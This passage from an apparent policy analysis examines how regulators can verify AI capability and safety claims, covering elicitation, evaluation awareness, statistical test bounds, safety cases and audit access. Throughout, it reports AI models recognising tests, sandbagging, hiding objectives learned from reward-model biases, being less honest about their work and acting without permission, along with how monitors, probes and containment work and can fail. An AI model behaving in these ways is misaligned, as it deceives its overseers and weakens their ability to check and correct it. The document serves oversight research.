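C ≥ S(e) for every e.

A tester wants to know the most a model can do, but observes only its score under a particular elicitation method, such as a set of prompts and tools. Better elicitation can raise the lower bound on the model's capability, but no single score gives an upper bound.

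Chance can also make a test understate what a model can do. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who ran the simulation only once would have had a 70 per cent chance of recording a failure. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model cannot complete an attack, because a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A success rate that low still matters, because an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to succeed.

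Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The first result may have been accurate for the older version. But both versions had the same public name, so a regulator who relied on the April result in May would have underestimated the newer one.

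### How much the setup matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It gives an unusually clean measure of elicitation because the same model can play the same games under two setups, though it doesn't test dangerous abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to *Results*, the table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the test. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

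The setups differ in what the model retains between moves. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra on both setups at several levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6 per cent on the adapted one, at a cost of $17,332. At the "low" level, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

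OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored only 7.8 per cent on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. ARC Prize answered that a common setup makes comparisons between companies fair. Both are right, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. A safety regulator should care more about the higher one, since a criminal who buys access to a model also gets the provider's features.

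### More computing time, higher scores

Testers also decide how long a model may work, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with far higher limits than usual, and let them submit more than one answer. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench rose only 0.3 points when the limit went from 16,000 to 10 million tokens.

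These averages are rough because the gains varied greatly between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. Someone breaking into a computer gets this kind of feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails.

The effect looks most worrying in hacking. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. According to AISI, the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a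 person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a large budget. Over the past year, time horizons grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Testing with a small budget therefore understates both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

Testing a model with a large token budget takes money and time, and both are short before a release. AISI notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report a curve of scores against computing time and describe their setup in full. SB 53 doesn't require developers to state the token budget in their published summaries. Adding that requirement would cost companies almost nothing and would let outsiders spot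 a weak test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It worries evaluators because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each.

The most direct way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions such as whether each exchange served a practical task or measured performance. It reports the results as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Needham and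 colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83, but they used different transcripts, so the two studies don't establish a trend. Li and colleagues also found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A poorly chosen mix of transcripts can therefore change which model appears most aware.

Evaluators also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite two findings from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of one set of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In 2026 Apollo found them in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the maximum, according to OpenAI's system card. These rates come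 from different tests, and they probably understate how often models recognise a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Anyone with access to a model's internals can avoid that problem by examining them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use.

So far, models seem to recognise tests much more often than they act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only 5 of 25 models had a gap above 1 per cent. Anthropic likewise saw only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. The research lab Transluce found that models adapt to whoever they believe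 they are talking to and are more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that newer models no longer reveal this recognition in their reasoning. Small average effects are reassuring about ordinary tests, but less so about the few that decide whether a company may release a model.

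In a capability test, awareness does most damage if the model does badly on purpose. Testers cannot yet reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

Evaluators respond mainly by making tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given to its coding tool, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce a new ending in a simulated workspace. It then had another model try to pick out the genuine record from each pair. That model chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6 per cent of these runs, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour, but testers could measure ability the same way.

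They can also give a result less weight. Apollo found little misbehaviour in three days with Astra, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model in either direction because the model showed so much awareness and the time was so short. Li and colleagues want developers to publish an awareness score beside every safety result so that readers can discount results themselves.

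### Does the task stand for the harm?

The lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test, and the harm the law addresses may be harder or easier to cause than those tasks are to complete. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once given access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A high score on an easy simulation can therefore overstate the danger, even if the test is otherwise sound.

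Flaws in a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's system card describes several examples. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed with the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from its training, and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In a protein test, the model was not supposed to know how many of five candidates were correct, but a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name, and some interim versions of the model worked out the answer from it. Another test scored DNA designs against a second model's predictions, so Astra might have scored well only by learning to copy that model's mistakes.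 OpenAI is retiring both biology tests.

Testers can measure cybersecurity capabilities more directly than biological ones, because they can set a task that is almost the harm itself. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, but no expert hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the browser's makers. The equivalent test in biology would mean asking a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, which nobody can responsibly do. Biological evaluations have to use substitute tasks, and someone must judge how well those predict performance on the real task.

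### Scores near the top

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's main set of hacking problems on every attempt, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI could tell that the model's time horizon was long, but the tasks were too short to show where its success rate would start to fall. In May 2026, AISI reported that success rates without a token limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon. It therefore kept the small budget for that estimate so that results would remain comparable across models, although it knew this understated what they could do.

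A score near 100 per cent on a saturated test is enough to show that a legal duty applies if the duty begins once a model matches human experts, but it can't show whether the model has reached a second, higher level set by the law. In Astra's case, OpenAI thinks that two of its four tests for the High level in biology may be saturated, and it uses a separate, much harder group of tests for the next level, "Critical". It also retired its tests for High cybersecurity risk because models had saturated them. Regulators who write a named test into law should expect it to go out of date, perhaps within a year.

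### What repeated testing can settle

Despite all this, capability claims may be the most checkable claims in AI safety. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a test, and nobody has to trust the company's account of its intentions. Seth and Sankarapu, who are sceptical of behavioural testing in general, accept that it is sufficient to establish that a capability is present. When several parties test the same model, their results add up in a simple way. If testers 1 to n obtain scores S₁ to Sₙ on the same valid tasks, then

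C ≥ max(S₁, …, Sₙ),

apart from sampling error. A careless tester cannot lower the bound, and a skilful one can raise it for everybody.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the number of testers matters. The security company Irregular, which OpenAI engaged as an outside tester, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, using a different setup, obtained working attacks on a hardened operating system and on a browser. The targets may not have been equally difficult, but a regulator who had seen only Irregular's results would have formed a lower estimate of Astra's abilities. OpenAI's positive findings are easy to check because the makers of the software can confirm that the flaws are real.

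Repeated testing therefore works well for showing that a particular version of a model can do a particular task. It also works for comparing models, provided that testers use the same tasks and budgets and a setup that suits each model. It works much less well for showing that a model is below a danger threshold. In that case, more testers help only if at least one has tried as hard as a capable attacker would and the model has not held back. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the amount of computing time beyond which adding more does not help a model complete harder tasks. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than one that is still rising, although a different setup might raise it further.

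Developers' own reports show this difference. OpenAI says that Astra is below the Critical level in biology because it missed the thresholds on all four current tests. On one, which measures how well the model predicts the effects of small changes to a protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. An outsider with the data could confirm the score, but the threshold came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and OpenAI admits that setting it was difficult. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

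A claim that a model lacks a capability is usually the kind that saves a company money. OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute rested on such a claim, and outsiders could not have verified it by running more tests. Legislators can avoid part of this problem by reversing the default, so that safeguards apply unless the developer provides strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, including the budgets and setups it tried. The regulator would still have to decide how much failed effort to elicit the capability is enough, but the developer would have a reason to test thoroughly.

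## Showing that a model is safe

Repeating a test can confirm that a model has an ability. A safety claim is harder to confirm because it covers what the model will not do, whoever uses it and whatever they ask, including in situations nobody has anticipated. One failure disproves the claim, but passing a test shows only that the model behaved well in that test.

Test results are therefore better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could act on those results without knowing how often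 the model would misbehave in ordinary use. If the model had passed the same tests, the company would have learned much less. In a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic admitted that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

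(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tests without a failure. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of 1 in 10 million still means 100 failures a day.

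| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

How much 100 failures matter depends on what the tester counts as a failure. A hundred usable answers a day about growing a pathogen would be alarming, even though most recipients could not or would not act on them, while the same number of rude answers would matter little. The tester's definition can also reward the wrong behavior. In the post that Ryan describes, Anthropic points out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a person in crisis without help.

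Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as those that control an aircraft. Engineers often wanted these programs to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still needed far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps a great deal if the versions fail independently, but confirming that they do requires as much testing as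 the method was supposed to avoid. Aviation regulators ended up checking how engineers develop such software, because they could not measure its reliability directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no particular opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. For a model, 30 million clean tests would justify even odds of getting through the next 30 million uses without a failure, which is 43 minutes of operation at a billion uses a day.

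### Why real tests prove less than the formula

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent, but large test sets for AI models seldom are. A developer might produce 30 million tests by taking 1,000 basic scenarios and having another model write 30,000 variations on each. If the variations on a scenario all pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 1,000 tests. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, which allows up to 3 million failures a day at a billion uses a day.

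The formula is also valid only if the tests contain the same kinds of requests as real use, in the same proportions. Developers can sample last month's conversations, but customers find new uses for a model after its release, and a new version may behave differently from the one the developer tested. Long conversations are a particular difficulty because, as Anthropic warns, people draw out harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. The average failure rate across ordinary users is almost irrelevant to an attacker who tries a thousand wordings until one works. The past-tense trick that Bengio and colleagues describe would have been extremely rare in a sample of normal requests.

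Developers can be mistaken about which conditions they have tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for tests in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed one case because it overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access.

A small change to the formula shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Let r be the probability that a failure which would occur in real use also appears in the test and that the grader notices it. The bound becomes

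p ≈ 3/(r × n).

If the grader misses half of the failures, the developer can compensate by running twice as many tests. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, r, the share of failures detected, may be close to zero for the failures that matter most, and then no feasible number of tests is enough.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test. Ordinary tests record whether a model gave a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a given question would produce one, which can be informative even when it is one in a million. This probability is tiny for most questions, but the highest probability in a sample tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows. They extrapolated that trend to forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis at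 up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

That is an improvement, since a developer could learn from thousands of tests what would otherwise have taken millions. The tester must still name the bad behaviour in advance and draw questions from the same population as real users do. The trend among ordinary questions also can't be used to predict the effect of a rare trigger absent from the sample. A regulator could reasonably ask for such forecasts, particularly for familiar kinds of misuse, but would still have to trust the sample.

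### The same behaviour from different aims

The hidden objectives that Seth and Sankarapu warn about need not be sinister. A model may have learned to do whatever earns approval from the people or programs grading it. It would behave differently from an honest model only when a lie would earn more approval than the truth and no grader could detect it.

A hidden objective is a worse problem than a rare failure. Each further test has a small chance of finding a rare failure, but further tests of the same kind may have no chance of revealing a hidden objective, because a model that has one can produce the same results as a safe model. Testers have to create situations in which the two would behave differently, or look for evidence other than behaviour.

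In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could do this. They deliberately gave a model a hidden objective, starting by training it on documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. It did not readily disclose this aim when asked.

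Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data and found the hidden objective, while the fourth could only converse with the model and failed to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite the experiment as evidence for interpretability tools. It supports them only in part, because the training data included the documents about the biases, and the successful teams could have discovered the objective by searching those documents. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave no such documents.

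Later studies used AI agents as auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent investigate the same model. It identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its investigations, and in 42 per cent when a second agent pooled the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The auditing agent did best with tools that only converse with the model, although tools for looking inside it sometimes helped. The agent also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them with written documents than with example conversations, so success rates depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted.

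The least encouraging result comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Taylor, Black and colleagues, in which testers could not reliably identify models that underperformed on purpose. One team trained five models, some of which performed below their ability in certain circumstances, and a second team tried to identify them. Conversation alone failed because some of these models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training with a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden its ability.

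How far should a clean audit reassure anyone? Suppose, to invent a figure, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, and that auditors who find one are always right. If they detect such objectives 75 per cent of the time, as three teams out of four would suggest, a clean audit lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7 per cent.

With a detection rate of 42 per cent, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent, and with a rate of 13 per cent, only to 8.8 per cent. Both rates come from tests on objectives that researchers planted, and nobody knows the rate for objectives that arise naturally. Testing also has a limit in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under cryptographic assumptions, that a model's trainer can plant some flaws that no efficient test will detect.

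### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that behave alike may still differ internally, which is why people who want to verify safety are drawn to interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which a probe tracked the model's internal tendency to refuse a harmful request. That tendency dropped sharply near the end of the reasoning, just before the model began to answer. Someone reading only the answer would have seen the model comply, with no sign that it had earlier been likely to refuse.

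Probes are already used routinely as alarms. At OpenAI, they check every token the model produces and form the first layer of a monitoring system. When a probe raises a warning, reviewer models examine the reasoning and actions behind it, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

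The later layers are there because even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Take the probes that caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If 1 response in 100,000 were deceptive, a billion responses would include 10,000 deceptive ones. Such a probe would catch at least 9,500 of these and miss up to 500. It would also flag about 10 million honest responses, so fewer than one warning in a thousand would be correct.

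A probe is harder to use as proof of safety than as an alarm. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so they must first get a model to deceive in ways they can recognise. If the probe detects nothing, the model may be honest, or it may be deceiving in a way that does not resemble the examples. If a developer keeps training a model until the probe stops detecting deception, the training may have changed how the model represents deception without removing it. More ambitious tools try to break a model's activity down into meaningful parts, but Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which these tools did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

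They propose that developers add three kinds of internal evidence to the access they already give outside testers: results from probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher alters part of the model's internal activity and sees whether its behaviour changes. This can show that the activity helps to cause the behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that the two occur together. They also want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural tests. That limit seems right for claims about hidden objectives.

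### How a safety case works

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so developers have begun to combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and later spread to other dangerous industries.

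A developer making a safety case starts with a claim, such as "employees can use this model inside the company without an unacceptable risk that it will copy itself to an outside computer". The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. It adds a fourth type for the future, in which people defer to AI advisers they have reason to trust. In the example, the developer might show that the model failed every escape exercise, that the network blocks large outgoing transfers, and that audits found no sign of a wish to escape. The developer also has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim. Failed escape exercises count only if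 the exercises were no harder than a real escape and the model was trying.

A safety case explains why the developer considers its test scores reassuring, which a list of scores alone does not. This lets a regulator challenge the developer's reasoning. For example, an inspector who doubts that the model was trying during the tests can point to the exact place where the argument depends on it.

### Where a safety case can break

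Some safety cases present evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that does this for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Low test scores might support such a claim, but only if the testers had elicited the model's full capabilities.

Another weakness is how the parts combine. Suppose a model can cause harm only by defeating three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single weakness defeats them all. Butler and Finelli's objection to independent versions of a program applies here too. For example, a model that had learned to recognise tests could undermine the capability test, the audit and the trial of the monitoring system at once.

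Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that many AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because nobody found anything wrong. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI developers cannot calculate a model's behaviour from its design. Still, a developer could record which dangerous material it left out of the training data and why, and an outsider could check that record.

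A safety argument written after the decision can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its owner already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that its long record meant it was already safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries about similar thinking in AI companies. Feakins and colleagues report his argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, and that his criticism applies to bad ones. Both views can be true, but a regulator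 who receives only the finished document may struggle to tell a proper safety case from a bad one.

Someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves that level undecided. If the developer sets the level and both writes and approves the safety case, the case has much the same weakness as the frameworks developers write under SB 53.

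### OpenAI's first safety cases

OpenAI published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and left out the use of finished models.

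Several of the recommendations would leave evidence that an outsider could examine. Developers should store records of their agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate at which training must stop. The programs that grade a model during training should not see its reasoning, so that the model is not rewarded for making its reasoning look good. An inspector could check the computer systems to verify how records are stored and what the grading programs see, without judging whether the model is safe.

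By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers. During research, the company depends mainly on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment", meaning the model's own good behaviour. It cuts frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

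Relying on containment first is sensible for verification as well as for safety, because an outside engineer can inspect cables and settings to check whether a cluster of computers has a route to the internet. Failed attempts to break out are weaker evidence, since a better attacker might succeed, but outsiders can repeat them with other models. Containment matters less once a model goes to employees and customers, who want it to use the internet and work with their files. OpenAI's argument then depends more on the model's alignment, which is the hardest part to check. The reviewers OpenAI names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a safety case can pass every stage without independent approval.

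### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside group has examined one such argument in detail, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning present across most situations. Misalignment limited to particular contexts might escape notice, but Anthropic expects little harm from it and thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one even if a model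 is pervasively misaligned. It also claims that it has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Much depends on Anthropic's claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, because it has only moderate confidence in its safeguards if that claim is wrong. It gives four reasons for the claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used adversarial training, the training it actually used, and its tests of the finished models. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. If models were good at concealing misalignment, at least two of the reasons would be weaker, because Anthropic relied on tests to judge both its earlier models and the finished ones. One limitation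 Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved its methodology after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

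METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, these are arguments from inability, control and trust, respectively.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. A method that would produce a low risk estimate either way provides little evidence, even when the estimate is correct. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

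METR's best guess would support Anthropic under a law that required the risk to be low, but METR's criticism of the evidence would count heavily against the company under a law that required the developer to demonstrate that the risk was low. METR had drawn a similar distinction before, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition. The review said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

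Limited capability also becomes a weaker argument for safety with every new model. Outsiders have trouble confirming it, since a poor score may mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. In November, METR returned to the question of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had extensive access to non-public data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the ability to automate AI research.

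## Who does the checking, and with what access

Anthropic showed METR examples that were missing from the published report, so METR could judge Anthropic's monitoring more harshly than the public could. No law required Anthropic to share them. The value of an outside check depends on what the checker may examine and who can withdraw that access.

### What each level of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send requests to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights and can mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, or train a copy further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. "Outside-the-box" access covers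 related material, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

Few claims need every kind of access. The table gives the least access that could settle some typical ones.

| Claim | Least access that could settle it | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain dangerous task | Ordinary use, or a version without safeguards if the model refuses | Very little, once it succeeds |
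| The company ran the tests its framework promises | Internal documents and logs | Whether the logs are complete |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Test records, and freedom to retrain a copy | Whether a better method exists |
| A probe catches most deceptive answers | The model's internal activity | Deception unlike the examples tested |
| Staff cannot switch off the monitoring unnoticed | Source code, live systems and interviews | Changes made after the visit |
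| The model has no hidden objective | Full weights and training data | Possibly the whole question |
| The company uses no undisclosed model | Computing records and staff across the company | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor |

Deep access creates a security risk for the developer, since every copy of the weights outside the company is another copy that could be stolen. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model can find software flaws doesn't need the weights. But to find out whether a company followed its own framework, a checker has to read logs and question staff, however skilled they are at testing models.

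Even an auditor with the full weights has to trust the company on some things, including that these are the weights it actually uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently certify that a developer isn't hiding something important.

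### Auditors who work by invitation

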